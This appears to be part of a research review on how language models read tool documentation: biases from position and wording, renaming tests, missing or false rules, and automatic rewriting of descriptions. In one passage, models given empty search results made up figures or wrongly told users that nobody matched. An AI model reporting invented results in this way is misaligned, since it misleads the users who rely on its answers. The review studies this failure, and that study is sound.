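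The tools were presented in both orders because position alone had a very large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool.

The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original, averaged over both orders. A model's two figures can add up to more than 100% because it could call both tools.

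| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Most effective", and "should be called whenever possible" | 78.3% v. 10.5% | 66.9% v. 8.5% |
| "Actively maintained" | 79.7% v. 18.6% | 47.7% v. 27.1% |
| A usage example | 47.3% v. 41.9% | 46.7% v. 29.3% |
| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% v. 46.5% | 37.4% v. 37.6% |

Assertive wording made GPT-4.1 and Qwen use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original, and combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. The effect of other edits depended on the model. Linking a tool to a famous company or person made GPT-4.1 use it more often but barely affected Qwen. Averaged over ten models, the assertive version was used 81.8% of the time and the original 7.3%, but rewriting a description in a professional tone made little difference (46.6% against 44.0%).

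These models had no better basis for choosing between the tools, so preferring the one described as better need not be a failure of comprehension. They may have understood the claim and treated it as true. Similarly, a model has to use the text to follow an instruction to call a tool whenever possible. The results show that models relied on unsupported claims in descriptions. Attaching the same claim to a tool that does the wrong job would test whether wording outweighs content.

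The order of the list is a simpler cue because it carries no information about what the tools do. Wu and colleagues gave three models 995 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar tools, and shuffled the list without changing its text. The chosen tool changed for roughly 13% to 17% of the requests, compared with about 1% at most when they ran the same order twice. Order therefore affects a noticeable share of choices between similar tools, and any test that edits a tool's description should be repeated with that tool in several positions, as Faghih and colleagues did.

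### An accurate sentence that misdirects calls

A factual addition can also change which tool a model calls. Huang found an example in SPRING-5, a benchmark of tools with deliberately defective documentation. The description of the `regional_index` tool was "Search the regional document index for a region." An AI model's rewrite repaired the defect by correctly stating that the user must have permission for the region and that the tool rejects unauthorized requests.

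When the model also had other tools available, some of its calls went to `capability_probe`, the most similar tool in the collection. These stray calls made up 0.3% to 2.8% of calls in four sets of runs with machine-written descriptions. None occurred in 2,064 sessions with the original or hand-written descriptions.

Huang thinks the new words about permissions led the model to call the tool whose name suggested checking capabilities, which would be a keyword effect. But a model that understood the sentence might also decide to check the user's permission before searching, and `capability_probe` sounds like the tool for that. The stray calls alone don't show whether the model was associating words or taking a sensible but unnecessary precaution.

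The problem may be larger when many tools are alike, which is rare in SPRING-5. Huang ran a separate test with BFCL, which includes deliberately similar tools. One rewritten description lowered the share of calls to the right tool from 100% to 87.5% for one group of questions, even though it seemed better than the original when read by itself.

### Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

Most of these experiments measure which tool a model chooses, and a model can often choose well without detailed reading. On MetaTool, Wu and colleagues used a small program that measures how similar two texts are by converting each into a list of numbers. Picking the tool whose description was most similar to the request was right 67% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The three language models they tested scored 71% to 75%. The similarity program cannot apply a rule or work out a tool's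 arguments, so a score in this range is weak evidence that a model can.

Wording may change which tool a model chooses without affecting the arguments it supplies. In the experiments with assertive wording, GPT-4.1 called at least one of the two tools correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical, and in 77.9% to 81.0% when the researchers added a sentence, depending on the sentence. The additions changed which copy of the tool the model called but hardly changed whether it could fill in the arguments.

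Getting the arguments right can also be harder than choosing the tool. Huang examined 121 BFCL questions that neither of two GPT-5.6 models answered correctly from the original documentation. The models chose the right tool for 119 of them, so a test that checked only the tool's name would have counted those failures as successes.

Parameter names seem to greatly affect how well models write a tool call's arguments. Wu and colleagues gave each model the name of a tool and let it write the rest of the call, then repeated the test with the parameters renamed `p1`, `p2` and so on. The share of calls that matched the tool's schema fell from 70% to 10% for Gemma 3 4B, from 27% to 0% for Qwen 3 4B and from 53% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models only had to copy the parameter names they were given, so many of these failures probably occurred because they used the names such parameters usually have.

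However, this test was unusually hard because the researchers chose tools that mostly did not suit the request. If a user asked to set an alarm for 7 a.m., the model might have to complete a call to a stock-price tool. In a related test, where steering forced the same switch, Gemma filled in Apple's stock symbol, although the user had never mentioned Apple. There was no sensible value to supply, and the tool's name determined what the model wrote.

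Live API-Bench cannot separate the two skills in this way, because it replaced the names of functions and arguments together. Also, to get the same column of data, a model fills in an argument in SLOT-BIRD but chooses a tool in SEL-BIRD. Renaming ruined performance on both, which suggests that without names, neither form of the decision is much easier than the other.

### What a renaming test needs to keep

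Names are often a legitimate part of the documentation, so a lower score without them does not prove that a model failed to read the rest. For example, the description of `count_visits` never explains which parameter is the library branch, because the name `branch` makes that obvious. If a tester renamed the three parameters `p1`, `p2` and `p3`, a careful human reader would have to infer from the types that `p1` is the branch.

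The tester should therefore add a sentence explaining each parameter and update the rule to "The count includes p2 and stops before p3". The tester should also use the new names in the January example, or remove the example so that the model can't copy its dates. The new names should be short and easy to tell apart, because look-alike strings caused so much trouble in program code. If the model still enters 1 April for a question about March, it has used the rule under unfamiliar names, unless it would have chosen that date anyway.

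If the score falls despite these precautions, the tester can add the old name to the description: "This tool was previously called count_visits." This restores the information in the old name while the tool keeps its new one. If the score recovers, that suggests the old name supplied something the description lacked. If it stays low, the model probably either depended on seeing the old name in its usual place or had trouble writing the new one.

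Swapping the names of two tools is a different test, because each name then conflicts with its description. If `count_visits` is swapped with the name of a tool that returns opening hours, a request for attendance figures shows whether the model chooses by name or by description. Choosing the tool whose description fits the request is good evidence that the model used the description. Choosing the tool whose name fits is harder to interpret, since a person who noticed the conflict might also suspect that the description was wrong.

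Renaming can also make a tool more familiar. Lin and colleagues argue that models do best on benchmarks whose names resemble those in their training data. If so, giving a tool a more conventional name should raise the score even with the same description, and the gain would reflect prior knowledge. To test this, the tester would have to choose a name that adds no information. Changing `end_date` to `end_date_exclusive` would probably help with questions about March, but the model could have improved by reading the rule in the new name.

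## Rules that cannot be guessed, and rules that are false

A model that picks the right tool under an unfamiliar name may still be relying on prior knowledge of how such tools usually work. Better tests of comprehension use tasks that require a rule the model could not have guessed, or documentation that contradicts what the model would otherwise assume.

### Twenty tools with one missing rule each

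Huang built the SPRING-5 benchmark, which has 20 tools and 344 tasks, around rules that cannot be guessed. For each tool, Huang wrote by hand a degraded description with a single planted defect and an honest one that states the missing rule. Rewriting a description cannot add, remove or rename a tool's parameters. Each tool is a small program that always returns the same result for the same call, which lets the benchmark check answers automatically.

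Huang chose the 20 tools from a hundred candidates. The main requirement was that a competent engineer would not guess the rule, and two other engineers reviewed every tool for this. One early candidate needed a start date and an end date together, but its description omitted this. The model supplied both anyway, because so many tools work that way. The end-date rule of `count_visits` might not qualify either, since a model that guesses between the two common conventions will often be right.

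Nine of the rules concern what a result means, five how parameters depend on one another, and four the form of a value. The other two restrict how a caller may use the tool. The nine rules about results are especially useful for testing comprehension, because a model can get an argument right by copying an example, but copying is little help in interpreting a number the tool returns.

### Cost index and gap closed

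SPRING-5 scores each task by the number of calls the model makes, and lower scores are better. Every task has an ideal number of calls, and the model may make at most 25. If the answer is wrong, the score is 25 regardless of how many calls the model made.

cost index = calls charged ÷ ideal number of calls

gap closed = (C₀ − C) ÷ (C₀ − 1)

C₀ is the cost index with the degraded description and C is the index with another description. A perfect index is 1.

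Suppose a tool has ten tasks that each need one call, and each wrong answer counts as 25 calls. With the degraded description, the model gets five right with one call each and five wrong, so the total is 5 + 125 = 130 calls and the index is 13. If a new description raises the number of right answers to seven, the total falls to 7 + 75 = 82 calls and the index to 8.2. The new description has closed 4.8 ÷ 12, or 40%, of the gap.

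Huang reports that the 25-call penalties make up 93–97% of every total, so the index is mostly a count of wrong answers. An index of 13 does not mean the model made 13 times as many calls as it needed. On the 60 tasks that the model solved under every rewriting method, it used 1.43 calls per correct answer with degraded descriptions and 1.02 with honest ones.

The main results are for GPT-5.6 luna, the weaker of two OpenAI models in the study. Its cost index was 13.35 with the degraded descriptions and 1.20 with the honest ones, so the honest descriptions closed 98.4% of the gap. For tasks that need one call, an index of 1.20 means that fewer than one answer in a hundred was wrong. The honest descriptions worked almost as well when the model also had the documentation of nine other tools, closing 97.3% of the gap.

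### Rewriting a description without knowing the rule

Huang also used several automatic methods to rewrite the degraded descriptions. The methods differed in what information they could gather about the tool before writing. The figure for the honest text comes from a separate run.

| Source of the new description | What the writer had to go on | Gap closed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EASYTOOL's method | The existing schema only | 1.0% (−10.3% to 12.3%) |
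| DRAFT, another published method | Its own trial calls | 10.4% (−1.4% to 25.6%) |
| Repeated small revisions | One session at a time | 12.9% (−2.8% to 32.6%) |
| One rewrite | All training sessions | 32.9% (14.4% to 55.0%) |
| Repeated rewrites | All training sessions, marked right or wrong | 58.2% (35.2% to 79.5%) |
| Huang's honest text | The rule itself | 98.4% (96.1% to 100.0%) |

A method that uses only the schema can make a description clearer or shorter, but it cannot add a rule that the schema does not contain. The schema-only method made almost no difference. The methods that used evidence of how the tool behaved did better, and more evidence helped. In a separate run, a single rewrite closed 14.2% of the gap when the writer read 20 sessions, 24.9% when it read 60 and 34.0% when it read all 172.

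These results suggest that a description's content matters more than its style, at least for tools like these. The model failed because it lacked a fact, and it succeeded when the description stated it.

The test gave a purely stylistic rewrite little to repair, though, because the degraded descriptions left out content but had no faults of layout or wording. The interval is also consistent with a gain of up to about an eighth of the gap. On the tasks that every method solved, the schema-only rewrite closed 18% of the gap in calls per correct answer. That is only about 0.07 fewer calls per task, and Huang gives no interval for it, but better wording may have slightly reduced the calls needed for some correct answers.

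SPRING-5 also does not show how well a model handles harder documentation. Each tool has one missing rule, which the honest text states in a short description. A real manual may have dozens of rules, some with exceptions, and a caller may need to combine several of them. Huang also did not reverse any rules. If each tool had a twin with the opposite rule and an equally honest description, a model that relied on the text would have to use the two differently.

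The stronger model, GPT-5.6 sol, solved the tasks for four of the 20 tools almost perfectly even with the degraded descriptions, so whether those four tools' rules can be guessed evidently depends on the model.

### Wrong answers with no sign of error

A model can sometimes learn a missing rule from an error message. In SPRING-5, this was often impossible. Huang examined 2,644 sessions in which luna had the degraded descriptions, and luna gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of them. In 857 of those 1,597 sessions (54%), the tool never rejected a call and luna neither retried nor declined to answer. For sol, the share was 50%. In these sessions, the model typically made a valid call, received a plausible number and reported it.

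Huang had tried to choose rules that would fail silently, but the choice of rule poorly predicted what happened. Of 13 tools expected to fail silently, six mostly gave some signal. Four of the other seven mostly failed silently.

One of the clearest cases was already in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, rather than planted by Huang. In the retail part, the description of an order-lookup tool includes a warning that order numbers begin with "#". When Huang deleted this warning and the example beside it, the cost index rose from the ideal to 17.4. Because Huang deleted both at once, it is unclear whether the model had used the stated rule or copied the example. Huang also removed the clarifications that τ-bench's maintainers had written for other tools, but none of those removals raised the index, so the model apparently did not need them.

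### Allowed values in commercial services

The same problem occurs in commercial services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ordinary requests and sent the resulting calls to live services. One service had a parameter for a person's department. Its description gave "executive" as an example but didn't list the other 17 or more accepted terms. A search for `hr` worked, but a search for `human_resources` or `engineering` returned no results and no error. In 88 attempts, no model chose an accepted term.

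The models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts on two other parameters, whose descriptions listed all their values. The models did more than match keywords. When a request asked for people with a "verified" email address, they chose the listed value `valid` in all 23 attempts. When a request asked for vice presidents, they chose `executive` in 20 of 22.

After Li and colleagues put the accepted departments into the schema as a fixed list, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. A fixed list also lets software reject other values, but across all the parameters, only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside the list. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from telling the models the options.

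All 88 failures involve the same parameter, so they show how consistently models fail on it but not how often such parameters occur. The researchers are also affiliated with the company whose software they used to reach the services. But differences between the models can't easily explain the contrast, because all of them failed without the list and nearly all of their calls were right with it.

Missing documentation did no harm when the models could guess the values. Another service's documentation did not mention that its language parameter takes two-letter codes, but every model used `en`, `es` or `fr`.

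Models rarely noticed when a search had failed. In 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the model tried another value in only 11, and it never found the right one. In 41% of cases the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. A wrong value may be worse than an empty result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserted faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% includes a good deal of false suspicion.

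### Incomplete documentation for guessable tools

Incomplete documentation had much smaller effects in an earlier test. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, used 212 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark of real web services. Much of the original documentation was incomplete, so they had GPT-4o fill the gaps, working from three finished examples and from sample calls with their results. They then removed the descriptions of the tools' functions, those of the parameters, or both.

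The last row gives the average over all nine models in the study, calculated here from the published scores.

| | Complete | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 57.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
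| Average of nine models | 60.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% | 55.1% |

Without any descriptions, GPT-4o completed only about five fewer of the 212 tasks, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. Complete documentation gave it less than 7% of the possible improvement. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models inferred what the tools did from tool and parameter names. Parameter descriptions mattered more on average, perhaps because a model cannot infer the required format from a name such as `date`.

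Small differences between the columns mean little. Qwen2.5 72B did better with no descriptions at all than with only the parameter descriptions missing, which is hard to explain except by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo was ahead of Llama with complete documentation and behind it without descriptions, but by less than a point each time.

GPT-4o wrote Xiong and colleagues' "complete" documentation and was also one of the models tested. Its text could contain errors, and unhelpful or false additions would make complete documentation look less valuable than it is. But the choice of tools probably explains more of the contrast with SPRING-5. Huang looked for rules that nobody would guess, whereas ToolBench contains ordinary services whose names often suggest how to use them. Both results fit a model that reads documentation and also guesses well. They are much harder to explain if the model reads poorly,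 because such a model should have failed SPRING-5 even with accurate documentation.

### Functions that changed after training

Software libraries change after a model's training ends, so they are another source of information that the model lacks. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected functions that developers had added or changed since December 2023. They kept a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation. This test is specific to each model and does not depend on anyone's opinion of what an engineer would guess.

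The filter keeps some tasks that the model could sometimes solve unaided, because a model with a 30% chance of solving a task will still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Part of the model's later improvement would therefore have happened without documentation.

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 67.2% of the 1,670 tasks when it had only examples. Adding the function's name and parameter list raised the result only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new functions, but from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose parameters had changed. All six models in the study gained more on changed functions than on new ones. The parameter list may help more with changed functions because the model has already learned their old parameters, and examples alone don't correct this.

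*When LLMs Lag Behind* examined what models do when they fail to correct such a habit. In 195 cases, models ignored the change even with full documentation and instructions to reason and check their work. They used only the old function in 16.4% of these cases, and more often (42.1%) left out the new function or parameter. In another 781 cases, the model adopted the change but the program failed, most often because of wrong parameters. Outdated memory is therefore only part of the problem, since many answers followed neither the documentation nor the old version.

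Asking models to reason first and to check their work against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran by 11.33 percentage points, but barely changed how many models took up the update. The models apparently had enough information to fix some of their mistakes but had not used all of it the first time. All 11 models have knowledge cutoffs before December 2023, so these rates probably understate how well current models would perform.

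For changed functions, adding the full documentation to a short note about the change improved results for nine of the eleven models. For the other two, the share of programs that ran fell, from 77.7% to 70.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 41.9% to 14.3% for CodeLlama 13B.

A program that runs may still be wrong, because some changes alter a function's result without causing an error. For example, a newer version of Python's `sum()` returns a slightly more accurate total that no longer matches stored accounts. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Checks with typical inputs passed 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen from the notes on the change reduced this to 6.5%.

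A test of outdated documentation also needs inputs for which the old and new rules give different answers. Suppose the library changed `count_visits` to include the end date but left the old description in place. If a question covered a period that ended on a public holiday, when the branch was closed, both rules would give the same answer, and a model that followed the outdated description would appear to be right.

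### False statements and prior knowledge

The studies above mostly gave models true information that they lacked. To find out whether a model follows the text or its own knowledge, a tester has to make the two disagree. Afendulev and colleagues did this with 155 simple facts. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents of four kinds, all with the same number of tokens. The last column shows how a tester could apply the design to `count_visits`.

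| Document | Example about the capital of France | Version for `count_visits` |
|---|---|---|
| True | The capital is Paris | The count stops before the end date |
| Counterfactual | The capital is Tokyo | The count includes the end date |
| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | A rule about a different tool |
| Neutral | Snow melted on the hills | The same kind of sentence |

Trials with the irrelevant and neutral documents give the baseline to subtract. If a model enters 31 March in 60% of trials with the neutral sentence and in 95% with the counterfactual rule, the rule accounts for only 35 of those 95 percentage points.

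Newer and larger models also follow false statements most of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mainly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. The second prompt also included a warning that a new source disagreed, so either the earlier answer or this warning could have lowered the rates.

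In this second version, all five models accepted the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6% of the least known subjects and 53.8% of the best known. A model may have had no firm answer about an obscure film. If the same holds for tools, a false description of a famous command such as `scp` should have less effect than one of an invented tool, and tests with invented tools will overstate how readily models accept documentation.

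How often the models followed the false sentence depended more on the prompt's instruction than on fame. When instructed to use only the document, they followed it nearly every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Any report of how often a model follows a false description therefore also has to include which source the prompt told the model to use.

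A test sentence that makes Tokyo the capital of France contradicts what a model has learned about geography. In tool use, however, the developer can choose almost any rule, and the documentation is usually the best evidence of that choice. A model therefore has good reason to accept a surprising description of an unfamiliar tool.

### False documentation in working agents

Errors in real documentation are often subtle. *DoGBench* (2026) examined user documentation written by AI agents and found invented features in 6.1% of submissions and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. Many of these errors presented a claim as generally true when it holds only under narrow conditions. For example, one agent wrote that version 4 of the software installer Helm applies changes in a new way by default. This is true for new installations, but releases created with the previous version keep the old method after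 an upgrade.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, tested flaws they found in published skills. They built 49 tasks, each designed so that the most direct solution would run into one of the flaws. Three models attempted every task without the skill, with the flawed skill and with a minimally repaired version. The scores are the average share of automatic checks that the result passed.

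| | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Runs in which the flaw caused a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 12% |

All three models did much better with a flawed skill than with none, so a manual with one error can still help. The harm from the error varied more across models than the benefit of the skill did. DeepSeek read the flawed skill in every run but recovered from the flaw in 56% of them, compared with 27% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen.

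The models recovered in 13 of 18 cases where the documentation and the program contradicted each other. They did worse when the documentation described a feature that the program lacked, which accounted for 41 of the 97 failures caused by a flaw. A careful reader can find a contradiction by comparing the two statements, but to notice a missing feature, a model has to search the program for it or test whether it works.

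This experiment is weaker evidence about reading than it first seems. When a skill's documentation and program disagreed, Fan and colleagues usually repaired the program to match the documentation. The score then rose because the tool now did what the unchanged text described. The researchers also counted a run as a failure caused by the flaw if the model merely ran a faulty script and passed on its output. The results measure how much a mismatch between text and tool lowers the score, but a mismatch could lower it even if the model relied on nothing in the text.

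An incomplete statement can mislead in the same way as a false one. Li and colleagues tested a car-search service whose documentation gave the condition of a vehicle as "used or new", although the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When a request asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars. They had treated "used or new" as a complete list, as most people would.

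### Instructions that a schema forbids

Some documentation contradicts itself. In 50 of the 121 BFCL questions that Huang's two models both got wrong, the description says to pass a value that the schema does not allow. In a music-search tool, for example, the year of a song must be a whole number, but the description says to enter "dontcare" if any year will do.

The correct action was to leave the parameter out, but the description never mentions this option. The models tended to invent a year or enter 0. They used special words of this kind in 721 of the 3,577 values where the schema allowed text, and in none of the 1,897 values that had to be numbers or true-or-false.

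The interface refuses text where the schema requires a number, so the models may have had no opportunity to obey the description. Their responses therefore do not necessarily show that they noticed the conflict and gave the schema priority. Inventing a year also does not suggest that they understood what the special word was for. A model that understood its purpose would look for another way to leave the year open, most obviously by omitting an optional parameter.

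A benchmark that scores only the final call counts these 50 cases as model failures, although the documentation's advice was impossible to follow. Rewriting can in principle repair such descriptions, since the contradiction is visible before any call, but the better of two automatic rewriting methods fixed only four of the 50.

### Scoring a model that rejects the manual

When a tool's description is false, the ordinary score is ambiguous, because following the description produces wrong results. A model that often follows the false description probably reads the text and trusts it. A low rate of following is harder to interpret, because poor reading and good judgement can both produce it. For example, if the description of `count_visits` falsely states that the count includes the end date, a model that still enters 1 April as the end date for a question about March may have ignored the description,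 relied on a habit, or had good reason to distrust it.

Testers who want to measure only comprehension can avoid this ambiguity by building two versions of the tool, each with an accurate description. One version excludes the end date and the other includes it, so the model has to enter 1 April in the first and 31 March in the second. A model that enters the same date in both out of habit would be wrong half the time. Because both descriptions are accurate, following the description never conflicts with entering the correct date.

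Testing judgement requires a different setup, in which the model can discover that the description is false. With `count_visits`, a call covering a single day would be enough. If the count included the end date as described, a call that starts and ends on 14 March would return that day's visitors. The actual tool returns zero, which is suspicious for a day when the branch was open.

The sequence of calls then helps to distinguish judgement from inattention. A model that enters 15 March from the start may never have used the description. One that enters 14 March, gets zero and then tries 15 March has probably followed the description, detected the mismatch and inferred the real rule. If it also tells the user that the documentation seems wrong, it almost certainly detected the error. Both models would get the same score if only the final answer counted, and a cost index would rank the second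 lower for its extra call.

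## Documentation of deployed tools and the effect of rewriting it

Researchers planted or selected most of the defects in the experiments so far. Two surveys of public MCP servers instead looked for defects that developers had left in their documentation, and several groups have built programs that repair such documentation automatically. If models' scores depend on how thorough and accurate the documentation is, these repairs should raise the scores.

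### Grading descriptions with a rubric

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. In 56%, the tool's purpose was unclear. For example, the whole description of PayPal's official `create_invoice` tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The researchers based their rubric on Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, including blog posts, Reddit discussions and Hsieh and colleagues' paper. It scores six parts of a description from 1 to 5: purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations, examples, and length and completeness. Purpose scores 5 if the text clearly explains what the tool does, how it behaves and what it returns, and 3 if the explanation is only basic. Three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) graded every description, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

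A small disagreement between models can therefore cause a defect to be recorded. For example, the purpose of the tool `airbnb_search` received scores of 3, 2 and 3 and counted as unclear, though one more point from one model would have changed that result.

The three models mostly agreed, with agreement of 0.76 to 0.90 on five parts of the rubric and 0.62 on examples, where 1 means identical scores. This shows only that the models applied the rubric in similar ways. No human graders checked the scores, and the models couldn't see the tools' code, so a detailed but false description could score 5. The rubric measures something close to thoroughness, and it also rewards length directly by setting a minimum of three or four sentences.

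### Comparing descriptions with code

The larger survey could detect false statements because it compared descriptions with code. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and had GPT-4o mini list the problems in each tool's description. The model grouped similar problems, and the researchers matched the groups to four standards. This produced 18 types of defect, shown here with the number of cases of each.

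| Standard | Defects |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear limits (1,137), undeclared behavior (931), nonexistent behavior (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behavior (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing statement of function (3,572), no statement of when to use the tool (2,972), confusing statement of when to use it (1,583) |
| Completeness | Missing return values (3,093), missing parameter descriptions (1,285), missing side effects (773), missing parameter types (14) |
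| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated description (154) |

Repeated names are the most common defect, at about 73% of the number of servers, but they may be harmless. A name such as `read_file` is clear by itself and causes confusion only when an application loads two tools that share it. Misstated parameter meanings are more serious because they can lead a careful reader to call the tool incorrectly.

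How common a defect seems depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. Hasan and colleagues found usage guidelines missing or inadequate in 89.3% of tools, whereas Wang and colleagues, who covered more than ten thousand servers, recorded only 2,972 cases with no statement of when to use the tool. Both surveys show that incomplete descriptions are common, but neither gives a reliable rate.

### The descriptions a model prefers

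Wang and colleagues also tested whether the four standards affect which tool a model chooses. For ten kinds of server, a model wrote descriptions that did well or badly on one standard. The researchers replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file" to detailed instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini chose each version.

| Standard | Good version | Poor version | Difference |
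|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

All versions of a server ran the same code, which the model could not see, so it had no way to know which description was true. The result for accuracy must therefore reflect a preference for something visible in the text, perhaps more precise wording about parameters, rather than for accuracy itself.

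Completeness mattered more when requests were detailed. Its effect rose from 3.6 points for the shortest requests to 8.3 for the longest. This may be because the model checked whether each tool met the user's requirements, or because a detailed request shares more words with a detailed description.

In another test, the researchers rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards, then had the model choose among five real servers, including that one, that did the same job. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 20% expected by chance, not with how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so some of the 52-point difference could reflect an existing preference. The test also does not show whether better descriptions lead to more completed tasks, because any of the five servers could do the job.

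### Task success after a full rewrite

Hasan and colleagues did measure task completion, using MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains and 202 tools. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the tool descriptions using the rubric and records of real calls to the tools. Median quality scores rose from between 1 and 2 to almost 5, but this is weak evidence of better documentation because the model had the rubric when it rewrote the descriptions and was also one of the three graders.

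The effect on tasks was less uniform. A step here is roughly one call to the model.

| | Success, original text | Success, rewritten text | Steps, original text | Steps, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Across these four models, the median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%.

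Only the Qwen3-Next comparison is controlled. For the other three models, Hasan and colleagues took the original-text results from the benchmark's own paper, because rerunning those tests would have cost too much. Any difference between the two teams' test conditions therefore counts as an effect of rewriting. One known difference is that Hasan and colleagues used another search service for the web tasks.

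Qwen3-Next solved 49 tasks with the rewritten text and 36 without it (p = 0.02). It also needed 26% fewer steps. The large increase in steps appears only in the three models whose baselines came from elsewhere, so it may not be an effect of the documentation. But Qwen3-Next also received shorter descriptions, without examples or parameter explanations, which might explain why it needed fewer steps.

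Hasan and colleagues also report that performance fell in 16.67% of cases, or four of the 24 model-domain pairings. In three of these, the model solved one task fewer. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 web search tasks instead of 15, but it was using a different search service. These results are poor evidence that rewriting does harm.

The gains were also uneven. Every model improved by at least 15 points in finance, but six pairings did not change, and the median gain over the 23 pairings that ran was only 2.57 points.

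The order of the models also changed. GLM-4.5 ranked first with the original text and third with the rewritten text, while GPT-4.1 moved from third to first. The borrowed baselines make this uncertain, and GLM-4.5 could not run the code-repository tasks with the new descriptions. Still, testing with only one version of the documentation would not have revealed that rankings may depend on which version is used.

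### Compression, trial and training

Automatic rewriting methods differ mainly in where they get their information. *EASYTOOL* uses only the existing documentation. It has ChatGPT write a short description of what the tool and its functions do, then add a sample situation with suitable parameter values. The method runs the sample calls to check that the values work. It shortened ToolBench's documentation from an average of 2,530 tokens per tool to 748, and RestBench's from 3,881 to 103.

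Rewriting the tool documentation raised the success rate on difficult ToolBench requests from 15.0% to 52.8% for ChatGPT and from 46.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4. The new text's brevity may explain the gains, but so may its consistent layout and examples, which the original often lacked.

*From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAFT, a method that revises a tool's documentation using new information gained by trying the tool. A model writes a possible request and calls the tool. A second prompt has the model compare the result with the documentation and suggest changes, and a third has it rewrite the text and propose what to try next. Each new request has to differ enough from earlier ones. The process stops when two successive versions of the documentation are nearly the same or after a fixed number of rounds.

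If the description of `count_visits` lacked the rule about end dates, DRAFT could find the rule by requesting a single day, but would probably miss it by requesting only whole months. Rules that cause no error when broken are hard to find by trial, which may be why DRAFT helped little in Huang's tests.

In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Trace-Free+, to rewrite tool descriptions without trying the tools. They first improved the descriptions of 991 tools, using general writing guidelines and lessons from failed calls. Early in training, the model often saw a summary of how an agent had used the tool. Later it usually saw only the original description and schema, so it had to learn what kinds of information were generally missing.

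Trace-Free+ rewrites descriptions without access to the tool, so anything it adds is an inference or a guess. One original description was "Get Walk Score", with the format parameter explained in words copied from a film service. The rewritten version limited latitude to between −90 and 90, which is true of any latitude. It also limited two options to the text "1", which is much harder to infer from the schema. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may invent restrictions, but they did not measure how often it does.

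### Scoring steps separately

An error early in a task can ruin every later step. If a model looks up the wrong film, for example, it will then request the wrong director's other films even if it uses the second tool correctly. Guo and colleagues avoided this by dividing each request into steps and running the correct call after each one, whatever the model had chosen, so that the model started every step with the right earlier results.

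A step counted as successful if the model chose the right tool and its call ran. A request succeeded only if all its steps did. GPT-4.1 decided which tool was right for each step, and the researchers agreed with it in 96 of 100 cases they checked.

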